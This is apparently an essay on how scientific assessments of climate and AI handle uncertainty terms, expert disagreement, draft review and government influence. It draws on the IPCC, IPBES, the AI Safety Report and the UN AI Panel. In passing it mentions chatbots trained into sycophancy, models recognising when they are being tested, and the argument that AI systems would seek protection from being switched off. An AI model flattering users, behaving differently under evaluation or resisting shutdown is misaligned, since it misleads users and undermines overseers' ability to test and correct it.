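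Mastrandrea and colleagues also match the precision of a finding to what is known. Authors may know only the direction of an effect, or they may also know its order of magnitude, a range, a probability or a full distribution. Authors could say with high confidence whether AI's electricity use will rise or fall, for example, without giving a figure. They also have to decide which mistake they would rather make. A team that demands strong proof before calling a model dangerous will raise few false alarms but miss more real dangers, and readers need to know which mistake the team preferred.

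IPBES uses a simpler scheme, often called the four-box model. Its authors judge the quantity and quality of the evidence and the level of agreement, then choose one of four terms.

| | Less evidence | More evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **More agreement** | Established but incomplete | Well established |
| **Less agreement** | Inconclusive | Unresolved |

The boxes are crude, but they distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence, which a rating of "low confidence" alone does not. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* includes evidence gaps of both kinds. AI's effect on jobs would be "unresolved", because serious studies point in different directions. The effectiveness of governance instruments would be "inconclusive", because there is little evidence of any kind. A government could narrow the gap on governance instruments by funding research,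 but for jobs it also needs someone to work out why the existing studies disagree.

### How readers understand the terms

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the likelihood scale as the IPCC intends. In experiments in 24 countries and 17 languages, published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2014, people read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. The estimates were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. When a sentence called more frequent heatwaves and heavy rain "very likely", which means at least 90%, only about 5% of readers answered in that range, and most put the probability at around 70%.

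Adding the numerical range next to the words brought readers' estimates closer to the definitions and helped them tell the terms apart. The results were similar across languages. The ranges did not eliminate the misreading, but few improvements to an assessment take so little effort.

Readers who interpret likelihood words as closer to 50% than intended will underrate well-supported findings and overestimate the probability of remote dangers. This matters for AI because many experts consider some of the most disputed risks improbable but very severe. Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that people interpret the same likelihood word differently depending on how bad the outcome would be, so an undefined "unlikely" is least reliable in passages about catastrophe.

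Assessment authors also differ in how they use confidence and likelihood terms. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors from different disciplines. Physical scientists knew the IPCC's guidance better than the others and followed it more often. Authors' confidence depended more on how good they thought the evidence was than on how far experts agreed, although the guidance asks them to weigh both. An AI panel that combines computer scientists, lawyers and doctors should expect larger differences, and would benefit from having its members rate a few sample findings together before drafting.

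### For and against consensus

Chapter teams at the IPCC look for wording that no member still opposes. The main benefit is authority. If experts from rival countries accept the same sentence, a minister cannot easily dismiss it as one faction's opinion, or pick the expert who suits the government's policy. Maria Ressa made this case to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026), she said that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the UN AI Panel's work, and that scientists from every region had looked at the evidence and "arrived at the same place".

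The best-known objection comes from *The Limits of Consensus*, a 2007 paper in *Science* by the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues. They argued that the IPCC's search for consensus had drawn attention to expected outcomes and away from extreme ones, and that governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than another show of agreement. One of their examples was sea level rise. The IPCC's 2007 projections ranged from 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists could not yet model well. The IPCC stated the omission, but a coastal planner who saw only the numbers could have mistaken 59 centimetres for something close to the worst case.

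Mike Hulme, a geographer who has written extensively about the IPCC, questions whether an assessment needs consensus to be authoritative. He would rather have experts show where they disagree and why. The risk is that people who oppose any action will quote the disagreement and ignore the rest. But they can find and quote dissenting experts even if the assessment leaves the dispute out, and they are easier to answer if it has already described the dispute.

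Consensus is also weaker evidence than it looks if people reached it through discussion. Mastrandrea and colleagues warned IPCC authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that people stay too close to the numbers in earlier drafts. They suggested that each author write down an individual judgement before the discussion begins, which makes it less likely that the first few speakers will sway everyone else.

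The IPCC later found a reasonable way to report extremes. Its 2021 volume on physical science gave a likely range for sea-level rise, then added, with a "low confidence" label, that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. The authors could agree on this statement without agreeing on how probable such a rise was. AI assessors could report loss of control over AI systems in the same way. The guidance also usefully advises authors to decide early which subjects need a collective view and which need a range of views, before they know who will be in the minority.

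### The AI Safety Report

Under the UK government's principles for the AI Safety Report, writers should acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees, and present the debate objectively. Contributors should also work towards a consensus among themselves, and if differences remain, the report "can" note dissenting views. Because the wording is "can", dissenters may ask for their views to be included but have no right to insist, and Bengio, as chair, makes the decision.

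In the opening pages of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues record no formal dissent but state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of any individual in the writing and advisory groups. This protects the contributors, but it also means that nobody has publicly endorsed the whole text, and readers cannot tell whether a sceptical writer who stayed silent agreed, lost the argument or ran out of time.

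The report is more informative about disagreement in the field. The January 2025 edition described experts as widely divided on whether humans might lose control of AI within several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest chance that deserved attention because the harm would be great. This description is honest, but it omits how many experts held each view, so a reader could easily assume the three groups were equal in size.

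The 2026 edition has the same problem with the future of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. To make this more specific, they drew on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which is better than only listing the possibilities. But "plausibly" covers anything from a small chance to a very good one. They also write that AI adoption "likely" remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%, but most readers of this report will take it to mean "probably".

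A sentence on biological weapons needs even more care. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. The wording is accurate and the caution sensible, but a hurried reader could mistake a failure to rule out the danger for evidence of it. An evidence rating beside the sentence would make that less likely.

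### "Broad consensus" at the UN

The UN AI Panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. According to the disclaimer in its preliminary report, the report represents a "broad consensus" and the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings. "Unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous". *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which recommended creating such a panel, contains nearly the same sentence with the same odd word. The only notable difference is that the older report claimed a "majority consensus". "Majority" implies more than half, whereas "broad" has no threshold, so the new disclaimer is less informative.

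At the June briefing, before the report was published, the European Union asked how the Panel settles real scientific disagreements and how they would appear in the report, and Britain asked whether the method would be published. Ressa replied that the members draft collectively, that any of them can challenge wording, add evidence or record that they cannot support a formulation, and that "dissent stays visible". Dissent may have been visible to the other members, but the published report attributes none to anyone and has no defined confidence scale.

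Bengio gave a fuller account of the drafting at the same meeting. Members ranked and chose seven working groups according to their expertise, and everyone could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings. A smaller editorial group with volunteers from each working group met weekly to make urgent decisions, and its meetings were also open to all. The process was fairly open for insiders, since a specialist in one group could object to another group's text, but few people with full-time jobs could have done so often in the month and a half the members spent writing.

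According to the UN's transcript of the 1 July launch, Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The disclaimer does not support this, since under it, no member is expected to endorse every point. The report also may not be a floor, because requiring broad agreement can remove reassuring claims that some members doubt as well as alarming ones. Members who think that loss of control is very unlikely would also have had to compromise. Without a record of what the members left out, outsiders cannot tell whether the report understates or overstates what the average member believes.

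Tucker and colleagues accuse the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI of smoothing over disagreement, and ask it to set out competing positions and the basis for each. The criticism is fair for most of the Panel's report, but not for the part on economics. That part compares forecasts that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years, forecasts that it will make the economy 5–7% larger, and a scenario of full automation in which output grows roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. It also cites a large exercise in which economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters gave separate estimates. These experts disagreed mostly within scenarios, meaning that even those who assumed the same rate of AI progress expected very different economic results.

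Bengio explained the same disagreement differently at the launch. He said that economists who reach different conclusions typically have different expectations of where AI is heading. Better forecasts of AI capabilities would settle much of the argument if he is right, but little of it if his own Panel's report is right. In that case, governments should fund research on how firms and labour markets adapt. Anyone who heard the press conference but skipped the footnote would have come away with the wrong idea of what to study.

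The footnote also conflicts with the main text. In the main text, the Panel reports the economists' median estimate that AI will contribute about 1.2% to annual productivity growth by 2030. The footnote describes the same 1.2% as productivity growth, without attributing it to AI. The difference is large because productivity would also grow for other reasons. A traceable account for each main finding would probably have exposed the mismatch.

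Some findings also became stronger in the executive summary. According to the body, automated laboratories produce data more than ten times as fast in materials research. The summary says they speed up the discovery of materials more than tenfold, which is a much bigger claim. The body says that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary gives the figure as "over 60%", changes the year to 1945 and omits the country. These changes may have been unintentional, since people who shorten a text under time pressure tend to drop qualifications. Requiring the summary to repeat the body's rating and scope would catch most such errors.

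Salvaggio argues that experts can reach consensus on wording that hides a political choice. He traces the definition of AI through four documents. In 2019, the OECD's definition referred to "human-defined objectives" and to systems that people design to operate with some autonomy. The OECD removed both references in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design, but the UN AI Panel left it out again, along with any mention of objectives. He thinks the wording of findings matters too. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", although companies trained them on human ratings that reward flattery and then released them.

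He is right about that sentence, and an editor could fix it by naming who did what. The Panel's text explains that people prefer agreeable answers but leaves out the companies' decisions. He is less fair when he says that the Panel uses benchmarks without acknowledging their limits, because the report discusses memorised answers, tests that have become too easy, and models that recognise when someone is testing them. It omits his other point, that a high score on an exam may be weak evidence of performance in a job.

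The Panel does not appear to have replied publicly to Salvaggio or to Tucker and colleagues. But Bengio, its co-chair, had said something close to Salvaggio's view before the criticism appeared. He told a journalist at the launch that AI is "not some God-given thing" and that humans develop it under rules and incentives that society can change. If he holds that view, the Panel should be able to add it to the definition without much difficulty.

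### Ways of recording disagreement

A minority statement lets named members explain why they reject a finding. It is the clearest way to record strong disagreement from a few members, and the threat of one can make the majority take an objection seriously. But on a panel of 40, it can make two dissenters look as important as the other 38, and a member whose employer dislikes a finding has an obvious reason to write one. A panel could limit abuse by requiring each statement to cite evidence, name its supporters and go through the same review as the main text.

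Setting rival positions side by side works better when the field is divided, as it is on how AI will affect jobs. Drafters describe each position in its strongest form, list the evidence for it and say what new result would count against it. However, readers don't learn how much support each position has, which is also a weakness of the AI Safety Report's three futures for AI.

Structured elicitation provides the missing weights. Each expert privately gives a probability for a precisely worded event, the group discusses the reasons, and each expert then answers again. Some methods also score the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend formal elicitation where it suits the problem. Elicitation takes time. Its results also depend on which experts take part, so a panel should treat them as a record of expert opinion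 and not as new evidence about the world.

Surveys suggest that AI experts disagree enough to make recording their disagreements worthwhile. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found two broad groups, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources or protection from being switched off.

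Field's sample was small, so the percentages may not hold for the whole profession. The result on unfamiliar arguments is still useful for planning an elicitation. Some experts may give low probabilities because they considered and rejected an argument, and others because they have never heard it. A discussion between the two rounds of answers would help distinguish these groups.

### Five experts and one risk

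Suppose five experts estimate the probability that an AI-assisted attack will shut down a country's power grid within ten years. Their answers are 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The panel wants one number for its summary and has three common ways to get it.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 17.6%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. For the geometric mean of odds, the panel turns each probability into odds by dividing it by the probability that the event does not happen. This gives about 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. Their product is about 0.00000407, and its fifth root is 0.0835. Dividing 0.0835 by 1.0835 turns the odds back into a probability of 7.7%.

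| Summary | Result | Narrowest main IPCC term | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6% | Unlikely | Three of the five experts said 5% or less |
| Median | 5% | Very unlikely | Two experts said 20% or more |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.7% | Very unlikely | How far apart the experts are, and how much one tiny estimate can move the result |

The choice of figure could decide policy. If protecting the grid is worth the cost only when the risk exceeds 10%, a government would pay for it after reading the mean but not after reading either of the other figures.

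The methods also respond differently when one expert's estimate changes. If the most worried expert had said 99% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 25.4% and the median would stay at 5%. If the least worried expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean would barely move, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 7.7% to 3.2%. This sensitivity to very small numbers is sensible if the expert has good grounds for the estimate, but not if the expert just meant "hardly any".

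The panel should therefore publish all five answers and ask the experts why they differ. Suppose the experts who said 5% and 20% both see a 50% chance of a successful attack if criminals obtain a sufficiently capable system, but the first puts the chance of criminals obtaining one at 10% and the second at 40%. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to assess a cause and its effect separately in such cases. The panel could then report that these two experts agree on how dangerous such a system would be in criminals' hands but disagree on how likely criminals are to obtain one. A government could then act to limit criminals' access without waiting for the experts to agree on a number.

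## Reviewing drafts and answering comments

Assessment bodies show their drafts to outsiders before publication because authors who have argued over a text for months may no longer notice its mistakes. Reviewers can correct these mistakes and point to evidence that the authors missed, but review also gives people with a stake in the findings a chance to change them. Its value therefore depends on who comments, how the authors respond, and whether anyone else can check those responses.

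### Three rounds of review at the IPCC

Experts review the full IPCC report in the first round, and experts and governments review it together in the second. Each of these rounds normally lasts eight weeks. In the third round, only governments take part, and they concentrate on the summary for policymakers.

The IPCC does not choose its expert reviewers, who register online by declaring their own expertise and agreeing not to quote or circulate the draft. Registration for the second draft of a special report on cities closed on 26 June 2026. UK government officials, in a notice to applicants titled *IPCC Special Report on Climate Change and Cities*, asked reviewers to keep any suggested changes to the summary consistent with the chapters and to look for ways to shorten the text. Reviewers are more likely to ask for another caveat or citation than to suggest cuts.

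Open registration of reviewers brings in people a selection committee would not have thought of, but it creates a lot of work. The IPCC's 2021 physical science volume had 234 authors and received 78,007 comments, about 330 per author. Authors must answer every comment in writing, so they may spend as long on a minor correction as on a serious objection.

Each chapter normally has at least two review editors, who take no part in writing it. They advise the authors on controversial points and report at the end on how the authors handled the comments. They cannot rewrite the text themselves, because the authors remain responsible for it. Review editors therefore need enough standing to tell eminent colleagues that a reply to a comment isn't good enough.

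IPBES follows much the same sequence, but it also consults people who would never register as expert reviewers. It holds workshops where indigenous peoples and local communities discuss drafts with the authors, because much of what is known about a forest or a fishery has never appeared in a journal. AI assessors could hold similar workshops. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites research in which machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who has dealt with such mistakes could probably improve a passage on medical AI, but is unlikely to fill in a reviewer's spreadsheet in English.

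### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's 2007 volume on climate impacts had more than a thousand expert reviewers, and still contained a well-known error. In the chapter on Asia, the authors wrote that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. No glaciologist had shown this, and the authors cited a 2005 report by the environmental group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article reporting the views of one Indian glaciologist.

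A careful reader could have spotted the problem without knowing any of this. According to the next sentence, the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, but glaciers that have disappeared cannot cover 100,000 square kilometres. The same section also gave the area of the Himalayan glaciers as about three million hectares, which is only 30,000 square kilometres. The larger figures appear to come from a 1996 report about all the glaciers outside the polar regions, and the date in that report was 2350.

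The comments and replies that the IPCC publishes show that some reviewers came close to catching the error. One pointed out the contradiction between the two sentences. The Japanese government asked how certain the statement was. Another reviewer cited research showing that some large glaciers in the nearby Karakoram range were growing, and the authors replied that they could not get hold of the papers. The claim stayed in the chapter until January 2010, when the IPCC admitted that its authors had not applied its standards of evidence properly.

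The claim was not in the summary for policymakers, so governments did not discuss it line by line. That limited the damage, but it also suggests that reviewers checked some parts of the report more closely than others. A regional chapter hundreds of pages into a volume gets far less scrutiny than a headline statement, although journalists and officials may quote from either.

The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council to review the IPCC's procedures. In its 2010 report, the Council concluded that the authors had not adequately considered some comments on the glacier passage, and that review editors needed to use their authority more fully. It attributed part of the problem to the volume of comments, which reached about 90,000 for the full assessment. It recommended that review editors identify the most important issues soon after each round. Authors would then answer those in detail,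 reply briefly to other substantive points and ignore purely editorial suggestions.

The IPCC adopted some of these proposals. It strengthened the guidance for review editors, set up a procedure for correcting errors in published reports and tightened its rules on sources that have not been peer-reviewed. Authors must now assess the quality of each such source, and under the rules newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. But the IPCC kept the requirement that authors answer every comment in writing, so they still have the workload that worried the Council.

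It is hard to say how well the reforms worked. No error in the later assessments has caused a comparable scandal, but such errors were rare before the reforms too. The authors cited WWF and not *New Scientist*, so the rule on magazines would not have caught the 2035 date unless somebody had traced the reference back to its origin.

### Which governments comment, and on what

The political scientists Lorenzo Crippa and Patrick Bayer have used the IPCC's published comments to study what governments want from a report and how often they get it. Both their studies concern the summary of the 2022 volume on mitigation (ways to reduce emissions). Governments sent 4,954 comments on a 43-page draft, about 115 per page. The text grew by 28% after the review, from 17,359 words to 22,212.

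Only 42 of the IPCC's 195 member governments commented, along with the European Union. The United States submitted the most comments, 540 (Crippa and Bayer, 2026, *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*).

| Government | Comments on the 2022 mitigation summary |
|---|---|
| United States | 540 |
| France | 393 |
| United Kingdom | 381 |
| Germany | 241 |
| Saudi Arabia | 202 |
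| India | 172 |
| Norway | 171 |

Small island states such as Saint Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and Saint Lucia also sent many comments for their size. Some governments that sent none may still have been represented, because small islands often agree on one country to speak for the group. But most of the world's governments sent no comments, which suggests that an invitation to comment is of limited use to a ministry with nobody free to read the draft.

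An earlier study, *Government Influence in Information Production in International Organizations* (Bayer and Crippa, 2025), divided the summary into 40 parts and compared the number of comments each government made on each part with features of that country's economy. Governments of countries with more oil wealth per person commented more. In the simplest version of the model, one standard deviation more oil wealth was associated with about 1.2 extra comments on each part, roughly a third more than average.

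The model's predictions for individual countries are less convincing. It predicts almost 13 comments per part for Saudi Arabia, with a margin of error from about 6 to 29. The 202 comments in the later study work out to only about five per part. The two studies count comments slightly differently, but the oil result is probably a better description of the general tendency than of the most oil-rich country.

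Governments also concentrated on the subjects that affected them most. Countries with large industrial sectors were more likely to comment on carbon capture, a technology for trapping carbon dioxide before it reaches the air, and those with large farming sectors were more likely to comment on land use. In both cases, the likelihood of commenting rose by about 40 percentage points for each standard deviation in the size of the sector. Countries that eat more beef were also more likely to comment on land use, but the difference was only about 15 points. A similar result for small islands and carbon capture was too uncertain to rely on.

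One sentence in the draft recommended carbon capture for the carbon dioxide that remains after other cuts in industry. Norway, a major oil and gas producer, wanted to delete the words that limited the technology to these remaining emissions, while Saint Lucia wanted a footnote on the technology's drawbacks. Argentina, a large beef producer, asked to replace "plant-based diets" with "low carbon options".

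Such comments are not necessarily improper. Bayer and Crippa point out that a government may be correcting a global report that overlooks local conditions, and a country with a big cement industry may know a lot about the costs of cleaning it up. Their study also measures only attempts to change the text, and the report's authors rejected both Norway's request and Argentina's, at least at this stage.

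### Do authors favour their own governments?

Whether a comment succeeds may depend partly on who reads it. Crippa and Bayer tested whether IPCC authors are more likely to accept comments from the government of the country where they work. They defined nationality by employer because an author's career depends more on the government that funds their university than on the one that issued their passport. In any case, about 77% of the IPCC authors worked in their country of citizenship.

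The researchers first removed comments from the European Union, purely editorial comments, and comments that made several points or referred to several parts of the text, which left 3,646. Two research assistants then compared the summary before and after review. For each comment, they recorded whether the authors had made any change that addressed it, even loosely, and whether the authors had deleted anything. The assistants agreed on 86% of the judgements about changes and 94% of those about deletions. The authors incorporated about 31% of comments, and about 8% led to deletions.

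Crippa and Bayer identified who was responsible for each decision by using the references in the summary, which link each statement to chapters of the full report. One American comment, for example, was a question about why solar and wind power had similar capacity but different shares of electricity production. The figure it referred to drew on two chapters with 24 authors in total. Three of them worked at American universities, so the share of co-national academics was 12.5%.

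Comparing countries directly would be misleading. Rich countries supply more authors, but they also have larger staffs to write good comments, and good comments would succeed even if every author were impartial. Some paragraphs are also easier to change than others. Crippa and Bayer therefore used "fixed effects", a statistical method that removes the influence of country traits that are the same for every paragraph and paragraph traits that are the same for every country.

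For example, suppose authors accept 45% of British comments on energy, where many of the authors are British, and 35% on land use, where none are. For comments from other countries, the rates are 32% and 30%. The acceptance rate for British comments is ten percentage points higher on energy than on land use, but the rate for other comments is also two points higher. British authorship might explain the remaining eight points.

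In the real data, each additional percentage point of co-national academics among the authors raised a comment's chance of success by about 0.7 percentage points. British academics made up 12% of the authors responsible for a paragraph on energy demand. Crippa and Bayer report that this raised a British comment's chance by about 9 percentage points, rather than the 8.4 that 12 times 0.7 gives, presumably because they used the unrounded figure. A British comment that otherwise had a 40% chance of success would therefore have had about a 49% chance with these authors.

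Where the differences are largest, the model predicts an acceptance probability of 0.43 for a government with no academics from its country on the responsible team, and 0.63 for one whose academics make up about a third of the team. Both exceed the overall acceptance rate of 31% because they are predictions for particular combinations of country and paragraph.

Few teams have that many authors from one country, so the effect on the whole summary was probably modest. If British academics made up 5% of the average team (an assumption for illustration), their presence would explain the success of about 13 of Britain's 381 comments. That could still matter if one of the 13 concerned a sentence that negotiators later relied on.

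The result held when Crippa and Bayer left out each country in turn, and when they allowed for the length and readability of comments. They also found that co-national authors made no difference to purely editorial corrections, where a government has nothing at stake. Governments did not comment more often on the paragraphs their own academics were responsible for, which makes it less likely that they had deliberately placed authors where they wanted changes.

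The evidence on deletions is weaker. The predicted probability of a deletion rose from 0.04 to 0.08 as the co-national share went from its lowest to its highest value, but with both kinds of fixed effects the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. With a different type of model, it largely disappeared.

Fixed effects do not rule out one important explanation for the main finding. They account for the general quality of Britain's comments and the general difficulty of a paragraph on energy demand, but not for Britain's particular strength in energy demand. If British universities are unusually good at the subject, they will supply more of the chapter's authors, and British officials will probably have better advice when they write their comments. The authors could then accept more British comments on merit alone. A comment's length and readability are poor measures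 of whether it is right.

Crippa and Bayer describe the pattern as bias because they treat the experts' draft as neutral and each change as making it more political. But the Americans' question about solar and wind led the authors to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity as solar panels of the same capacity. That comment counts as a success for a government with authors from its own country, and it improved the summary.

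### The survey and the experiment

If authors do favour their own governments, Crippa and Bayer think career incentives are the reason. Governments appoint scientists to national commissions and nominate them for international posts. They also decide which fields get research money, and IPCC reports may influence those decisions. An author could therefore benefit from accepting a comment that draws attention to her own field, even if no official speaks to her about it.

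To test this, they invited all 1,201 IPCC authors from the fifth and sixth assessments to take a survey, and 225 did. About 60% said they had become authors partly to be more visible as leading researchers, 27% to influence research funding and 26% to build a record for future appointments. Two thirds thought that IPCC reports affected national research strategies. Almost half had felt, or heard colleagues describe, a conflict between protecting the report's integrity and promoting their own research.

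These answers make the career motive plausible, but they do not show that it affected any decision about a comment, because an author who wants to be well known can still treat every government alike. Only 19% of those surveyed responded, and authors with strong views about politics in the IPCC may have been more likely to answer.

The argument against direct government pressure is weaker than it looks. Crippa and Bayer found no reliable favouritism among authors outside universities and research institutes, a group that includes ministry officials, and concluded that governments were not pressuring authors. But the estimated effect for this group was 0.005 per percentage point, compared with 0.007 for academics, and the estimate was less reliable largely because the group was small. Only about a dozen authors worked for national ministries, too few to show whether they behaved differently.

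The survey also included an experiment, which 167 authors completed. Each saw up to six invented draft statements, with a government comment on each. One comment asked the authors to call human influence the "primary" driver of warming instead of the "dominant" one. The software randomly attributed each comment either to the government of the country where the respondent worked or to a foreign one. If authors favoured their own governments, they should have accepted more of the comments attributed to those governments.

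Authors did not favor comments attributed to their own governments. They accepted about 54% of the comments attributed to foreign governments and about five percentage points fewer of those attributed to their own. Among the 113 academics, the difference was three points in the same direction. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 19 authors from outside research were almost 20 points less likely to accept a comment attributed to their own government, but that group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

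Crippa and Bayer had preregistered the opposite prediction, and they report that it failed. They argue that the experiment removed two conditions that make favouritism possible. Real authors decide in teams, so nobody can trace a decision to one person, and they can justify it with evidence from the full report. In the experiment, each author decided alone with no report to cite, and may have wanted to look impartial. The invented comments probably also offered little career benefit, since none was written to promote the respondent's own research.

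A simpler explanation, that authors in real reviews accept more comments from their own governments because those comments are better informed, deserves at least as much weight. If it is right, the difference should disappear when quality is held constant. It did in the experiment, where a comment had the same wording whichever government's name appeared beside it. However, the experiment was too small to settle the matter. Crippa and Bayer estimate that it would have needed about 400 people to detect a difference of the size they observed, so a few points of favouritism remain possible.

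Together, the two studies give good evidence that governments comment in line with their interests, and fair evidence that they succeed more often when their own academics handle the comments. They do not show why, and they cover only one summary from one assessment. Even so, an assessment body could reasonably ask authors from other countries to check the replies authors write to their own governments. This would take little work and would help protect innocent authors from suspicion.

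### Who reviews the AI reports

The AI Safety Report has a shorter review process than the IPCC. Bengio and colleagues sent early drafts of the 2026 edition to specialists in each subject. A combined draft then went to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. Governments had no separate round. The writers and the chair considered the feedback and incorporated it "where appropriate".

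The published list of reviewers is fairly varied. It includes 30 civil society organisations (among them the African Centre for Technology Studies and the Mozilla Foundation), 18 companies and about 70 informal reviewers. But the list doesn't always make industry ties clear. NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, is listed under civil society. The informal reviewers are listed without employers, so the list doesn't show that James Manyika and Allan Dafoe worked for Google.

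At least five of the civil society organisations that commented on the report also employed people who wrote it, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI. An organisation is less likely than an outside reviewer to say that a chapter by its own staff should be rewritten from scratch. Its comments may still be excellent, and such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field.

The AI Safety Report seems to have had no review editors. The people who wrote a passage or led its writing also judged the objections to it, and Bengio made the final decisions. The Himalayan case shows the risk of this arrangement, although it also shows that review editors do not always prevent mistakes. Two or three of the report's senior advisers could take on the role, provided they had not advised on the chapters they were checking.

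Bengio's team does not appear to have published the comments or its replies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic asked for changes to the passages on safety testing, or how the writers responded to any such requests. In its principles for the report, the UK government promised transparency and an open process. Publishing a list of names partly fulfils that promise, but the list does not show how much influence each person had.

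The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had even less outside scrutiny for its first report. In describing how they worked, the members mention their own meetings but no external review, and promise "wider consultation with external experts" later. According to the United Nations, the Panel may consult outside experts informally. The 40 members come from different fields and read each other's drafts, which can catch many errors. But they had only three months to produce the report, and all of them had an interest in finishing it on time.

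The reference list shows signs of haste. More than a dozen works appear twice under different numbers. Two entries on language technology in African healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one must be wrong. These errors don't affect any major finding, and any assessment produced so quickly would contain some. But they show that nobody checked every reference, the same failure that let the 2035 date into the IPCC's chapter.

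The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also state as fact that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The figure may well be about right, but it is an estimate from an outside analyst's note, which they cite through a Reuters news story. Under the IPCC's rules, reviewers could have asked for a better source or for the word "estimated". AI assessors can't avoid such sources altogether, because companies often publish nothing better, so they need reviewers who will trace claims back to their original sources.

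The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can do better with its first full annual report, which it will present in May 2027. The resolution that created the Panel lets it consult outsiders and contains nothing that would prevent an open review. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, connects the long cycles of the IPCC and IPBES with their extensive review of drafts. An annual report cannot copy all of that, but one open round of about four weeks, with review editors who pick out the main issues as the InterAcademy Council suggested, would still be a large improvement on having no open review.

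### What outsiders could test with published comments

Tucker and colleagues want the UN AI Panel to publish the evidence that people submit, its responses to expert feedback, and records of its deliberations. The first two requests are easy to support, but publishing records of deliberations is more doubtful because members who expect a transcript may stop admitting that they are unsure or have changed their minds. The IPCC publishes comments and replies but not what authors say to each other in meetings, and this gave Crippa and Bayer enough material for their work.

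With the same material, researchers could test whether companies have more influence on AI assessments than other reviewers do. Suppose companies and civil society groups each send 100 comments on a draft, and the authors accept 45 from companies and 30 from civil society. A critic would call this evidence that companies had captured the process. To check, researchers could remove the commenters' names and ask independent experts to judge how well the evidence supports each comment.

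| | Companies | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Well-supported comments accepted | 40 of 60 (67%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Weak comments accepted | 5 of 40 (13%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| All comments accepted | 45 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

In this example, the authors treated comments of similar quality almost identically. Companies did better overall because they sent more comments backed by good evidence. That would mean the authors showed no favouritism, but it would raise another problem, since companies can support their comments with data that nobody else has. The remedy would be to give civil society reviewers better access to evidence, not to replace the authors. The study of IPCC comments lacks a blind rating of this kind.

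If companies instead got 30 of their 40 weak comments accepted, the authors would need to explain why. The AI Safety Report's team could learn something by running this test privately on the comments it already holds, even if it never published them.

Published replies would also help readers who have no interest in statistics. A regulator who doubts a sentence could see whether a reviewer had raised the same doubt and how the authors answered. A researcher whose work is missing from the report could learn whether the authors had rejected it or never seen it. Authors would probably reply more carefully if they knew others would read their replies.

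There are reasonable objections to publishing review comments. A company might share a test result only if it stays confidential, and an employee might criticise their employer's safety record only anonymously. Some reviewers might also use public comments to advertise their own position. The IPCC limits this by publishing comments only after the report is finished, and AI bodies could do the same. They could also withhold a reviewer's name on request but still give the type of employer, so that researchers could compare companies' comments with everyone else's.

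An open review of a report on AI would probably attract many comments written by AI. Some would be useful, since a model can check every one of a thousand references. But one person could use AI to send 5,000 plausible objections in an afternoon, and the work would stall if authors had to answer each one. A limit of perhaps 20 comments per reviewer, with a separate form for factual corrections, would make reviewers choose the points that matter most to them.

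If a developer sends unpublished data to support a comment, the authors could publish the comment and their reply, state that they had seen data they could not release, and say whether they had changed the text because of it. If the developer objects even to that, the authors should leave the text as it was. Otherwise, a finding about the company could change for reasons that no reader could examine.

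## Approving the summary for policymakers

IPCC authors decide how to answer reviewers' comments, but governments must agree to every sentence of the summary for policymakers, in a session that usually takes a week. The session gives governments a stake in the findings, but also a chance to weaken or remove those they dislike.

### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Besides line-by-line approval, the IPCC has two less detailed kinds of endorsement. Governments adopt, section by section, the synthesis report that combines the volumes of one assessment. They accept the chapters of a full report, which means they consider the chapters comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed the wording and may dislike much of it.

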